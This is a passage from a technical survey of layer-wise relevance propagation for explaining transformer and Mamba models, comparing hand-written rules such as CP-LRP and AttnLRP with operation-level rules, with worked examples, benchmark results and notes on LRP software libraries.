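# Architecture-specific and operation-level relevance propagation for transformers and state-space models

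## Relevance propagation, transformers and state-space models

Relevance propagation is a family of methods for explaining a single output of a neural network, such as the score for "negative" that a network gives a film review. These methods pass the score backwards through the network's calculations, dividing it at each step among the values that went into the step, until every word in the review has a share. Bach and colleagues proposed the best-known version, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), in 2015 for convolutional networks, which were then the standard image classifiers. Researchers have since extended it to the transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, and to Mamba, a recurrent alternative.

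For each extension, people wrote new rules by hand for the parts that older architectures lacked. A more recent approach attaches one rule to each basic array computation, such as an addition or a matrix multiplication, and applies the same rules to any model that consists of those computations. The two approaches differ mostly where a model multiplies two values that both depend on the input, which transformers and Mamba models do constantly.

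### How LRP divides a score

An attribution is a list of numbers, one for each input feature. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, define the task as finding the contribution of each of an input's $N$ features to one chosen output of the network. They don't specify what "contribution" means, and every method defines it differently. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions, because each one has to define, for example, what it means for a feature to be absent. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, so a plausible-looking heatmap is weak evidence that the method behind it is right.

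The assumption specific to LRP is conservation, which means that the total relevance should stay the same from one step of the backward pass to the next. The pass begins by setting the relevance of the chosen output equal to its score. If conservation holds at every step, the relevances of the inputs add up to that score.

Most of the work happens in linear layers, where each output is a weighted sum of the inputs, $z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j$. The most common rule for such a layer is the epsilon rule:

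$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

$R_j$ is the relevance already assigned to output $j$. Input $i$ receives the same fraction of $R_j$ as it contributes to the sum $z_j$. The small number $\varepsilon$ keeps the denominator away from zero. Published versions differ slightly. For example, *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee, Smith-Halverson and Millan Arias, 2025) uses the denominator $z_j + \varepsilon$, without the sign, which moves a negative $z_j$ towards zero.

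A small network shows the arithmetic. Take two inputs, $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, and a layer without biases:

$$z_1 = 3x_1 - 2x_2 = 4, \qquad z_2 = x_1 + 4x_2 = 6$$

Let the final score be $f = 2z_1 + 0.5z_2 = 8 + 3 = 11$. The relevance of the output is 11, of which $z_1$ gets 8 and $z_2$ gets 3. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the next step down is

$$R_1 = \tfrac{6}{4}\cdot 8 + \tfrac{2}{6}\cdot 3 = 13, \qquad R_2 = \tfrac{-2}{4}\cdot 8 + \tfrac{4}{6}\cdot 3 = -2$$

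The two shares add up to 11, so the layer conserves relevance. The second input gets a negative share because, on balance, it lowered the score.

The $\varepsilon$ term can break conservation. With $\varepsilon = 1$ in the same layer, the shares become about 10.5 and −1.5, so roughly 2 of the 11 units are lost. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) describes this absorption as the purpose of the term, which removes relevance where contributions are weak or contradict one another. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), which used a fairly large $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 at every layer, reports a smoother distribution of relevance. Biases absorb relevance too. If $z_1$ had a bias of 1, the score would rise to 13 but the inputs' shares would still be 13 and −2, and the missing 2 units would belong to the bias. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer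 Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) suggests setting all biases to zero to check an LRP program, because only then should the sums match exactly.

The gamma rule favours positive evidence. It adds to every positive weight an extra $\gamma$ times that weight, in the numerator and the denominator alike:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i\,(w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_k x_k\,(w_{kj} + \gamma w_{kj}^+)}\,R_j$$

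where $w^+$ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. With $\gamma = 1$ the small layer gives 10.6 to the first input and 0.4 to the second. The total is still 11, but the second input has changed sign. Both answers satisfy conservation, so conservation alone cannot pick between them.

In this form the gamma rule suits layers whose inputs are never negative, because a negative input times a positive weight is negative evidence, which the rule would amplify. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) uses a generalised version that amplifies contributions with the same sign as the sum $z_j$. Setting $\gamma$ to 0.25 in the convolution layers of a vision model helped slightly, but the rule gave no clear improvement in language models. Similarly, according to Arras and colleagues, the epsilon rule works well on text, while convolutional image models do better with rules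 that treat positive and negative contributions differently.

### Gradient times input, and holding values constant

The gradient of the score with respect to an input measures how fast the score changes as that input changes. Multiplying each gradient by the input's value gives an attribution called gradient times input, which takes little compute. In the small network, it gives the same shares as the epsilon rule. The gradient for $x_1$ is $2\cdot 3 + 0.5\cdot 1 = 6.5$, so its share is $6.5 \times 2 = 13$. The gradient for $x_2$ is $2\cdot(-2) + 0.5\cdot 4 = -2$, so its share is $-2 \times 1 = -2$.

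The match is general, and Arras and colleagues prove it in a few lines. Suppose that the relevance of each output of a linear layer already equals its gradient times its value, $R_j = \frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j} z_j$. The chain rule gives the gradient of an input as $\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j w_{ij}\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j}$. Multiply both sides by $x_i$, replace $\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j}$ with $R_j / z_j$, and the result is

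$$x_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$$

This is the epsilon rule with $\varepsilon = 0$. The assumption holds trivially at the top of the network, so it holds at every linear layer below.

Activation functions sit between the linear layers and are applied to each value separately. LRP normally passes relevance through them unchanged. Ancona and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to computing an ordinary gradient but replacing the activation's slope $g'(z)$ in the chain rule with the ratio $g(z)/z$. For the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs $z$ when $z$ is positive and zero otherwise, the slope and ratio are equal, so basic LRP is identical to gradient times input in a ReLU network. For a sigmoid at $z = 0.01$, the slope is about 0.25 but the ratio is about 50, because the sigmoid does not pass through the origin. Ancona and colleagues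 found that LRP gave no meaningful attributions in networks with such activations, because the relevance concentrated on a few features.

Their equivalence covers networks "without multiplicative units". The product $y = ab$ shows why the restriction is needed. When $a = 3$ and $b = 4$, gradient times input assigns $4 \times 3 = 12$ to $a$ and $3 \times 4 = 12$ to $b$. The total is 24, twice the value of $y$.

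One repair treats $a$ as a constant during the backward pass, so $a$ receives no relevance and $b$ receives all 12. PyTorch does this with `detach()`. Another repair splits the relevance equally. It computes $y$ as $\tfrac12 ab$ plus a constant of the same value, so each factor receives 6. Both repairs conserve relevance and leave the model's output unchanged, but they assign different relevance to $a$.

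The same trick yields many other rules. To pass relevance unchanged through an activation, one writes its output as $z$ times the constant $g(z)/z$. For a rule that counts only positive contributions, Arras and colleagues write the layer's output as the sum of its positive terms, times a constant that restores the true value. To apply any of these rules, one holds the chosen values constant, runs the framework's ordinary gradient calculation, and multiplies the result by the input. Because no rule explicitly divides by $z_j$ any more, the linear layers need no $\varepsilon$. Arras and colleagues also found the method faster than a toolbox that computes relevance layer by layer, by a factor of 1.8 to 2 on the language model BERT and about 1.5 to 1.6 on a Llama model with a billion parameters.

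*Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) states the general idea with matrices. Each step of LRP replaces the usual matrix of derivatives with another matrix, and the method conserves relevance if every column of that matrix sums to 1. In the small network, the column for $z_1$ holds the fractions 1.5 and −0.5, and the column for $z_2$ holds 1/3 and 2/3.

Integrated gradients needs no propagation rules. It averages the ordinary gradient along a straight line from a baseline input, often all zeros, to the real input, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two inputs. The resulting shares sum to the difference between the model's outputs for them, but each explanation requires many gradient calculations, and the user has to choose the baseline.

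### Modules, tensor operations and the computation graph

Programmers assemble a network from modules, named building blocks such as a linear layer, an attention layer or a normalisation layer. When the program runs, the framework carries out tensor operations, each of which is a single computation on arrays of numbers. Some modules amount to one operation. Others bundle many, and layer normalisation is a good example. It rescales a vector so that its entries have mean zero and variance one, and then applies a learned scale $s$ and shift $b$:

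1. take the mean, $m = \mathrm{mean}(x)$
2. subtract it, $d = x - m$
3. square and average, $v = \mathrm{mean}(d \times d)$
4. add a small constant and take the square root, $r = \sqrt{v + c}$
5. divide, $n = d / r$
6. multiply and add, $y = n \times s + b$

For $x = (2, 6)$ and a negligible $c$, the mean is 4, the deviations are −2 and 2, the square root is 2, and $n$ is $(-1, 1)$.

An architecture-specific rule for this module uses the fact that $r$ is a standard deviation. It usually holds $r$ constant, which makes the rest of the module linear, so the epsilon rule applies. An operation-level rule applies to subtraction, or to division, wherever it occurs, and doesn't use the fact that this particular divisor is a standard deviation. But it carries over unchanged to root-mean-square normalisation, the variant in Llama models, which leaves out the subtraction of the mean. Lee and colleagues'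 main complaint about module rules is that people can keep inventing new kinds of module, each of which needs its own rule, while the operations inside them recur.

To compute gradients, the framework records which operations produced which values in a computation graph. The nodes are operations, and the edges run backwards from each operation to those that supplied its inputs. They lead from the model's output, which has no incoming edges, to the data and learned weights, which have no outgoing edges. A backward pass visits the nodes in an order that ensures each operation propagates relevance only after receiving it from every later operation that used its result. In the list above, the squaring and the division both use the deviation $d$, so the subtraction that produces $d$ must receive relevance from both before propagating it further.

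Relevance propagation can use the same graph as gradients, but it sometimes requires values that computing gradients does not. The derivative of $a + b$ with respect to either term is always 1, so the framework saves memory by storing neither term. Dividing relevance between $a$ and $b$ in proportion to their sizes requires both.

### Attention

A transformer represents a text as a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of one). Its central module, attention, lets each token's vector draw on the others. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the version in use today. Three linear layers turn the token vectors into queries $Q$, keys $K$ and values $V$. Then

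$$Z = \frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad A = \mathrm{softmax}(Z), \qquad O = AV$$

The scores $Z$ measure how well each query matches each key. The softmax function takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials for that query, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. The output $O$ is the sum of the value vectors multiplied by these weights. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the dimension of the key vectors, keeps the scores from growing with that dimension and pushing the softmax into a region where its gradients are tiny.

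Suppose one token has attention scores of 1.1 and 0 for two tokens. The softmax gives weights of about 0.75 and 0.25. If the values are the scalars 4 and 8, the output is $0.75\cdot 4 + 0.25\cdot 8 = 5$. If the weights are treated as fixed, this last step is a linear layer, and an output relevance of 5 is split into 3 for the first token and 2 for the second. But the weights also depend on the same tokens, through $Q$ and $K$. Published rules for attention differ on whether $A$ should get a share of the relevance and how that share should pass back through the softmax.

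Each transformer layer runs several attention calculations in parallel, followed by a small feed-forward network. Each of these two blocks has a residual connection, which adds the block's input to its output, and a normalisation step. Relevance propagation therefore has to handle two products of input-dependent values, a softmax, additions and normalisations in every layer, as well as the linear layers for which the original rules sufficed.

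### The selective state-space model

Attention compares every token with every other, so its cost grows with the square of the text's length. A state-space model instead reads the sequence one step at a time and keeps a running summary, the state $h_t$:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$ and $y_t$ is the output. $A_t$ controls how much of the old state is kept, $B_t$ how the new input enters the state, and $C_t$ what the model reads out. $A_t$ is unrelated to the attention weights $A$. In earlier state-space models, these three were the same at every step. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) introduced selective state-space models, in which they depend on the current input.

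Mamba's state update depends on the input mainly through a step size $\Delta_t$, which the model computes from the input. The transition is $A_t = \exp(\Delta_t A)$, where the learned matrix $A$ is the same at every step. The larger $\Delta_t$ is, the more the new input replaces the old state. Gu and Dao show that in the simplest case the update becomes $h_t = (1 - g_t)h_{t-1} + g_t x_t$, where the gate $g_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on $x_t$. With an old state of 4 and an input of 10, a gate of 0.1 gives a new state of 4.6 and a gate of 0.9 gives 9.4.

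Writing out three steps, with $h_0 = 0$, shows how close this is to attention:

$$y_3 = C_3A_3A_2B_1x_1 + C_3A_3B_2x_2 + C_3B_3x_3$$

The output is again a weighted sum of inputs, with weights that depend on the inputs. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) notes that relevance passes easily through the recurrence once $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ are treated as constants, because the recurrence is then linear. This ignores the influence a token has by changing those parameters, for instance by making the model forget everything before it. That influence matters to what the model can do. When Gu and Dao tested models on copying marked tokens that appear at random positions, a model with fixed parameters reached 18.3% accuracy, and the same model with input-dependent parameters reached 97.0%. Holding the parameters constant during propagation might still give good attributions, but it leaves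 out the mechanism that distinguishes Mamba from its predecessors.

A full Mamba block contains one more product. The input goes down two branches. In the first it passes through a short convolution and an activation called SiLU, and then through the state-space update. In the second it passes through a linear layer and SiLU, and the result acts as a gate, which multiplies the output of the first:

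$$y = \mathrm{SSM}(x) \times \mathrm{SiLU}(\mathrm{Linear}(x))$$

The multiplication is elementwise, and both factors depend on the input. SiLU contains another such product, because it multiplies its input $z$ by the sigmoid of $z$.

In *Mamba-3*, Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) add a term for the previous input to the state update, so that each new state combines the old state, the previous input and the current input, with data-dependent coefficients. They find that the new layer can do without the short convolution. They also report that layers from Mamba-2 and a related design now appear in large hybrid models that match pure transformers. The new update is still linear if its coefficients are held constant, so the same approach to relevance propagation still applies, but code written for the first Mamba block needs revision.

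### Two tests of faithfulness

An attribution is faithful if it matches what the model's output depends on. Researchers have no direct measurement of this for large models, so they remove parts of the input and observe how the model's score changes.

To compute the perturbation score, the tester ranks the features by relevance and removes them cumulatively, once from the least relevant upwards and once from the most relevant downwards, recording the model's score after each step. If the ranking is good, the model's score stays high in the first pass and drops quickly in the second. The perturbation score is the area under the first curve minus the area under the second, so higher is better. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, for example, replace pixels with zeros in ten equal steps and track the score of the predicted class. Random attributions score about zero (−0.001 on their image model).

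In the small network from earlier, removing $x_2$ first gives scores of 11, 13 and 0, and removing $x_1$ first gives 11, −2 and 0. The areas are 9.25 and 1.75, and the perturbation score is 7.5. The epsilon and gamma rules both get this score because both rank $x_1$ above $x_2$, even though they give $x_2$ different signs. The test measures only the order of the features. It also relies on inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as a sentence with half its words blanked out, so a drop in the score may reflect the strangeness of the input more than the loss of evidence. Using both removal orders is partly meant to cancel this effect. The result also depends on how many features are removed at once. Ancona and colleagues covered parts of an image with grey squares and found that only the larger squares picked out the main subject.

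The leave-one-out score removes a single feature and puts it back before trying the next:

$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input without feature $i$. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, use it as their reference for judging LRP. One of its attractions is that it depends only on the function the model computes, however the programmer wrote it. In a purely linear network it agrees with LRP exactly, and the small network again gives 13 and −2. It needs one run of the model per feature, which is why people want a cheaper approximation in the first place.

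Leave-one-out scores keep sizes and signs, but they handle interacting features poorly. You et al. give the example of a product of three inputs, $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$. Setting any one input to zero removes the whole output, so each scores 24 and the scores sum to 72. No method that conserves relevance can reproduce those scores. Redundancy causes the opposite error. If a review calls a film "dull" twice, deleting either word may change nothing, so both score near zero even though the prediction depends on them. A perturbation curve would detect this dependence because it eventually removes both words. The two tests can therefore favour different methods. You et al. found that, of two sets of rules for attention, the one with the weaker record on perturbation-type tests agreed better with leave-one-out scores.

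## The case for architecture-specific rules in transformers

The rules for older networks handle three parts of a transformer badly: products of two input-dependent values, the softmax, and normalisation. The rules fail differently on each, and the known fixes depend on understanding what the operation does. This is the main argument for writing rules by hand.

### Where plain propagation fails

The earlier attention example had scores of 1.1 and 0, weights of about 0.75 and 0.25, and values of 4 and 8. With the weights held fixed, the values received 3 and 2 of the output's 5 units of relevance. If the values are held fixed instead, the weights also receive 3 and 2. Applying the epsilon rule to both the weights and the values therefore assigns 10 units, the same doubling as for the product $ab$. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) proves that this doubling occurs in any matrix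 product of two input-dependent factors, apart from the small amount that $\varepsilon$ absorbs.

The softmax has a different problem. Even when all of its $N$ inputs are zero, each output is $1/N$, so part of every attention weight doesn't come from the scores. This part behaves like a bias, and gradient times input assigns it to no input. In the example, the 5 units at the attention weights become about −0.8 at the scores. The sign is negative because a higher score for the first token moves attention towards the value 4 and away from the value 8, which lowers the output. The scores are products of queries and keys, so this amount doubles to −1.65. Added to the 5 units at the values, that leaves 3.35 of the original 5 units for the layer below.

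Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, derived a general formula for this error. Assuming centred scores and values, the relevance that gradient times input gives to all inputs of an attention head is

$$\sum_j R(y_j) + 2\sum_j \mathrm{Cov}_j(q, x)^\top \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}$$

where $y_j$ is the output for token $j$, and $\mathrm{Cov}_j$ is the covariance between the scores $q$ and the values $x$ under that token's attention weights. In the example the covariance is about −0.8, which accounts for the missing 1.65. Scores and values come from the same tokens, so the covariance is unlikely to be zero. It also differs between heads, so some heads get too much relevance and others too little.

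Gradient times input loses nearly all of the total relevance at a normalisation layer. Doubling every input to the layer leaves its output almost unchanged. The sum of gradient times input measures how the score responds when all inputs grow in proportion, so it is almost zero. Individual shares can still be large, but they cancel. Ali and colleagues show that the fraction of relevance that remains is $1 - \frac{v}{c + v}$, where $v$ is the variance and $c$ is the small constant under the square root. With $v = 1$ and $c = 10^{-6}$, about a millionth remains. On a graph transformer that classifies handwritten digits, they found that the sum of the attributions was almost anticorrelated with the model's score.

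### CP-LRP

Ali and colleagues' solution, which later papers call CP-LRP (for "conservative propagation"), holds the attention weights constant and applies the epsilon rule with $\varepsilon = 0$:

$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\,p_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}\,p_{i'j}}\,R(y_j)$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the weight of input token $i$ in output $j$. The queries and keys receive nothing.

For layer normalisation, the method holds the standard deviation constant, so only the subtraction of the mean redistributes relevance:

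$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\,(\delta_{ij} - \frac1N)}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}\,(\delta_{i'j} - \frac1N)}\,R(y_j)$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise, and $N$ is the number of entries in the mean. For the vector $(2, 6)$ from earlier, both outputs depend only on the difference between the entries, $6 - 2 = 4$. The first entry therefore gets $-2/4 = -0.5$ of the total relevance and the second gets $6/4 = 1.5$. Root-mean-square normalisation has no mean to subtract, so each entry simply keeps the relevance of its output.

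In code, CP-LRP calls `detach()` on the attention weights and the standard deviation, then computes ordinary gradient times input. This takes no longer than computing the unmodified gradient.

Ali and colleagues tested the two rules separately and together on nine datasets, seven of them text. In one test they started with blank tokens, restored the real tokens from most to least relevant, and measured the area under the curve of the correct class's probability. Most of the gain over gradient times input in this test came from the normalisation rule. On the SST-2 film reviews, gradient times input scored 0.847, the attention rule alone 0.855, the normalisation rule alone 0.907, and both together 0.908. On IMDB, another set of film reviews, the attention rule alone lowered the score from 0.920 to 0.911. The attention rule mattered more when they removed the least relevant tokens first and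 measured the squared change in the output. In that test, the error on SST-2 fell from 1.78 with the normalisation rule alone to 1.56 with both.

Arras and colleagues note that early code for CP-LRP used LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the activation functions in the feed-forward blocks. CP-LRP results in different papers may therefore come from slightly different rules.

The obvious objection to CP-LRP is that it explains which values the attention step combined, but not why it gave them those weights. If a word affects the output only by directing attention to another word, CP-LRP assigns it no relevance for that effect.

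### AttnLRP

AttnLRP, developed by Achtibat and colleagues, also assigns relevance to the attention weights. It splits a product's relevance equally, so each of $N$ factors gets $1/N$. Achtibat and colleagues derive this rule in two ways. The first starts from gradient times input, which assigns the whole product to every factor, and removes the excess evenly. The second uses the Shapley value from game theory, which averages a factor's contribution over all the orders in which the factors could be added. If absent factors count as zero, the product stays at zero until the last factor is added. Each factor is last in equally many orders, so all factors get the same share.

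In the matrix product $O = AV$, each output is a sum of such products. The epsilon rule divides the relevance among the terms of the sum, and the equal split then halves each term's share:

$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp} + \varepsilon}\,R(O_{jp})$$

The rule for $V_{ip}$ is the same except that it sums over $j$. In the example, the attention weights receive 1.5 and 1, and so do the values.

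The weights' relevance then has to pass through the softmax. AttnLRP uses a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near its actual input by a linear part plus a constant. The linear part determines the inputs' relevance, and the constant absorbs the rest. Let $z_i$ be the scores and $a_j$ the softmax outputs. The derivative of $a_j$ is $a_j(1 - a_j)$ with respect to its own score and $-a_i a_j$ with respect to any other score $z_i$. Multiplying by the score and by $R(a_j)/a_j$, and summing over the outputs, gives

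$$R(z_i) = z_i\Big[(1 - a_i)R(a_i) - a_i\sum_{j \neq i} R(a_j)\Big] = z_i\Big(R(a_i) - a_i \sum_j R(a_j)\Big)$$

The first score in the example receives $1.1 \times (1.5 - 0.75 \times 2.5)$, or about −0.41. The second score is zero, so it receives nothing. The queries and keys split the −0.41 equally. The values hold another 2.5 units, so about 2.1 of the 5 units reach the layer below, and the softmax's constant absorbs the other 2.9.

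AttnLRP is therefore designed not to conserve relevance at the softmax. Achtibat and colleagues argue that a function whose output is positive when all its inputs are zero has something like a bias, and that forcing the relevance back onto the inputs is dangerous. Some earlier methods passed relevance through the softmax unchanged, and another spread the constant's share evenly over the scores. Both approaches would assign relevance to the second score in the example even though its value is 0, and the next step down would divide by that 0. When Achtibat and colleagues tried both on the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model, relevances reached magnitudes of $10^{15}$, whereas they stayed between −4 and 4 with AttnLRP and CP-LRP.

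The Taylor rule, too, has a weakness when one attention weight is close to 1. The softmax's derivatives vanish, and the constant term absorbs all the relevance that reaches the softmax. This does limited damage within attention because half of the relevance still passes through the values.

AttnLRP ends up with the same rule for normalisation as CP-LRP. Achtibat and colleagues derive it from a Taylor expansion around zero and drop the constant, so each value passes its relevance through the division unchanged. Expanding at the actual input, which gives a usable rule for the softmax, would let the constant absorb almost all the relevance here. I think this is the best argument for designing rules by hand, because the right reference point depends on how the function behaves, and Taylor expansion alone doesn't determine it.

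### AttnLRP's original tests

Achtibat and colleagues published AttnLRP in 2024 and compared it with CP-LRP and about eight other methods. For LLaMA 2, they used the perturbation score on 4,000 samples per dataset. On IMDB reviews, gradient times input scored 0.12, integrated gradients 1.23, CP-LRP 1.72 and AttnLRP 2.50. On next-word prediction for Wikipedia articles, the same methods scored 0.18, 4.05, 7.85 and 10.93.

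They also tested question answering, where they counted how often the most relevant token lay inside the correct answer in the text. One of the models was Mixtral 8x7b, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a small router with its own softmax decides which feed-forward networks process each token. Like LLaMA 2, Mixtral also has gated feed-forward blocks, which multiply two branches much as a Mamba block does. CP-LRP holds the gate and the router's weights constant, while AttnLRP gives both a share. To see where the improvement came from, Achtibat and colleagues replaced CP-LRP's rules with AttnLRP's one type of layer at a time:

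| Where AttnLRP's rules apply | LLaMA 2, IMDB | LLaMA 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (CP-LRP) | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 |
| Attention | 2.09 | 9.49 | 0.70 |
| Attention and gated feed-forward blocks | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.78 |
| Attention, gated blocks and router | – | – | 0.96 |

More than half of the gain on Mixtral came from outside attention. On Flan-T5-XL, which has neither gates nor a router, AttnLRP scored only slightly higher than CP-LRP (0.94 versus 0.91). The choice of product rule seems to matter more in models that contain more products.

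In vision transformers, by contrast, the rule for ordinary linear layers mattered far more than the treatment of attention. On ImageNet photographs, CP-LRP with the epsilon rule had a perturbation score of 2.53. Switching its linear layers to the gamma rule raised the score to 6.06, and AttnLRP with the gamma rule reached 6.19. Achtibat and colleagues found their settings ($\gamma = 0.25$ for convolutions, 0.05 for most linear layers, and the epsilon rule for the projections inside attention) by searching for the best perturbation score, which is also the score they report. They warn that other models may need other values.

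Assigning relevance to queries and keys lets researchers rank the components inside attention as well as the input tokens. Achtibat and colleagues' demonstration, however, concerned feed-forward neurons. In the small language model Phi-1.5, they used AttnLRP to find a neuron that supported the answer "Arctic" to a prompt about where ice bears live. When they switched it off and amplified another neuron, found with a prompt about sugar, the model placed the bears in a candy store. CP-LRP also assigns relevance to feed-forward neurons, so the demonstration doesn't distinguish AttnLRP from CP-LRP.

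### A comparison on subject-verb agreement

Arras and colleagues (2025) tested the methods on about 29,000 natural sentences, without removing any input. In each sentence, a language model has to choose between the singular and plural form of a verb, and they used the methods to explain the difference between the model's scores for the two forms. The correct form depends on the verb's subject, so a good attribution should highlight the subject. They identified the subject with a grammar parser and used only sentences where the model chose correctly.

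Besides CP-LRP, AttnLRP and two gradient methods, they included ALTI-Logit, which splits the output score among the model's blocks. It also holds the attention weights constant, but it doesn't trace the contributions of feed-forward blocks back to earlier tokens. The table shows how often one of the two most relevant tokens belonged to the subject:

| Model | ALTI-Logit | CP-LRP | AttnLRP | Gradient size | Gradient times input | Random |
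|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | – | 0.688 | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.292 | 0.080 |
| BERT large | – | 0.560 | 0.641 | 0.555 | 0.212 | 0.080 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.867 | 0.738 | 0.705 | 0.592 | 0.262 | 0.277 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.885 | 0.823 | 0.779 | 0.579 | 0.321 | 0.277 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.690 | 0.690 | 0.884 | 0.283 | 0.365 | 0.241 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.614 | 0.747 | 0.885 | 0.275 | 0.377 | 0.241 |

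Gradient times input does little better than chance on GPT-2 and only somewhat better on Llama, which supports the claim that transformers need modified rules. But no set of rules is best in every case. AttnLRP is clearly ahead on Llama, while both methods that hold attention constant beat it on GPT-2. Arras and colleagues couldn't explain the difference, since the two architectures share most of their components. CP-LRP also did better than AttnLRP in the leave-one-out tests by You and colleagues, so AttnLRP's early lead on perturbation scores didn't show that it was the better method overall.

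The results also depend on the metric. Arras and colleagues also checked whether tokens in the subject had positive relevance and all others had zero or negative relevance. Most methods did worse than chance on this measure, and Arras and colleagues concluded that the assumption behind it was wrong. They also found that an earlier benchmark had marked the first subject as correct, even if it belonged to another verb. Fixing this raised ALTI-Logit's score on GPT-2 small from about 0.60 to 0.81 on a measure based on the subject's rank.

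A model could also choose the right verb form by using other words, such as a determiner or a second verb. An attribution that faithfully showed this would score lower. The test measures how well attributions match the grammar, which is a reasonable proxy for faithfulness only if the model relies on the subject.

### Relevance for positions

Attention on its own ignores word order, so transformers need positional encodings to mark each token's position. BERT and GPT-2 add a learned position vector to each token's input embedding. Llama models instead use rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key in every layer by an angle that depends on the token's position.

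Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, argue that all earlier LRP methods for transformers overlook this part of the input. For an added position vector, the point follows directly from conservation. If $E_i$ is the embedding, $P_i$ the position vector and $z_i$ their sum, the epsilon rule gives the position

$$R(P_i) = \frac{P_i}{P_i + E_i + \varepsilon}\,R(z_i)$$

If the embedding entry is 3, the position entry is 1 and the relevance is 8, the position should get 2 units of relevance. A heatmap that shows only the embedding's share leaves out those 2 units.

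Rotary encoding multiplies the query or key by a rotation matrix. Bakish and colleagues treat the matrix as an input and give it half the relevance of the rotated query plus half that of the rotated key. Their method builds on AttnLRP because AttnLRP sends relevance to queries and keys, whereas CP-LRP does not. They collect the positional relevance separately in each layer, keep only the positive values, and add these to the positive relevance of the token's embedding.

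The test of adding tokens from the most relevant down was also run on LLaMA 2 with IMDB reviews, where the method raised the area under the curve from 0.779 with AttnLRP to 0.796 and cut the squared error from 7.63 to 6.52. On LLaMA 3 with eight billion parameters, the area rose from 0.365 to 0.377 for multiple-choice questions, but only from 0.559 to 0.562 for next-word prediction. In image models, the method did better by about 4 points on average when the least relevant patches went first. When the most relevant went first, it did worse than AttnLRP in half the comparisons, by at most 1.2 points.

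The details of the LLaMA 2 result complicate the argument from conservation. When positive values were not collected separately in each layer, the area was 0.759, which is below plain AttnLRP. Much of the benefit therefore depends on this step, which discards negative relevance, so the shares no longer add up to the model's score. The older rules also need not lose relevance with rotary encoding, because a program that treats the rotation as a fixed linear layer passes all the relevance on to the unrotated query or key.

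Surprisingly, positional relevance alone scored 0.374 on the multiple-choice questions, above AttnLRP's 0.365. But this relevance comes from queries and keys, which depend on the words as well as their positions, so the gain might come from collecting query and key relevance layer by layer rather than from position itself. Even so, the paper shows what an architecture-specific approach can add. A person had to decide to treat a rotation matrix as part of the input, because nothing in the computation graph marks it as input.

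### From formulas to software

LRP software also has to apply each rule at the right place in a running program. Zennit, a PyTorch library for LRP, does this by overwriting the gradients of modules. Users choose a composite, which maps rules to modules, for example the epsilon rule to every linear layer. According to Zennit's *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers*, each rule then attaches a hook to its module. The hook is a function that PyTorch calls whenever the module runs. It tracks the module's input and output and intercepts the gradient between them.

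This design works well for image classifiers made of standard layers. But Zennit's *Getting started* guide warns that the library works only on models built entirely from modules, including the activation functions. Transformer code often multiplies queries and keys with a plain function call inside the attention module, and a module hook can't attach to that call. Zennit's *Writing Custom Canonizers* page suggests that users who control such a module split it into smaller modules. If the computation doesn't separate into parts with compatible rules, they may have to write a new rule for all of it. Zennit's canonizers handle a related problem by merging certain layers before propagation.

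Captum, a general PyTorch library for attribution, also ties its rules to layers. According to the documentation for its *LRP* class, each type of module has a default rule, which users can override by setting a `rule` attribute on a particular layer. Layer types without a default need manual work. One user on GitHub found that a video model failed because Captum had no entry for three-dimensional convolutions. Adding the type to Captum's list by hand made the program run, but the user wasn't sure the results were meaningful.

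LXT, the library that accompanies AttnLRP, is made for transformers. Its original version, described in *Quickstart for the Mathematical Explicit Version*, came with source code for LLaMA, T5 and Mixtral rewritten to use LRP-compatible operations. The guide's vision transformer example combines LXT with Zennit's gamma rule and produces heatmaps for 15 pairs of $\gamma$ values, which the user compares by eye. Choosing this way is risky because the most attractive heatmap may not be the most faithful.

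The developers have stopped maintaining that version. The current one uses the modified gradient times input that Arras and colleagues worked out. It patches a model family's code, which means that it replaces selected functions when the program starts, and then runs PyTorch's normal backward pass. LXT's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Transformers* page, for version 2.1, lists these families:

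| Model family | Status |
|---|---|
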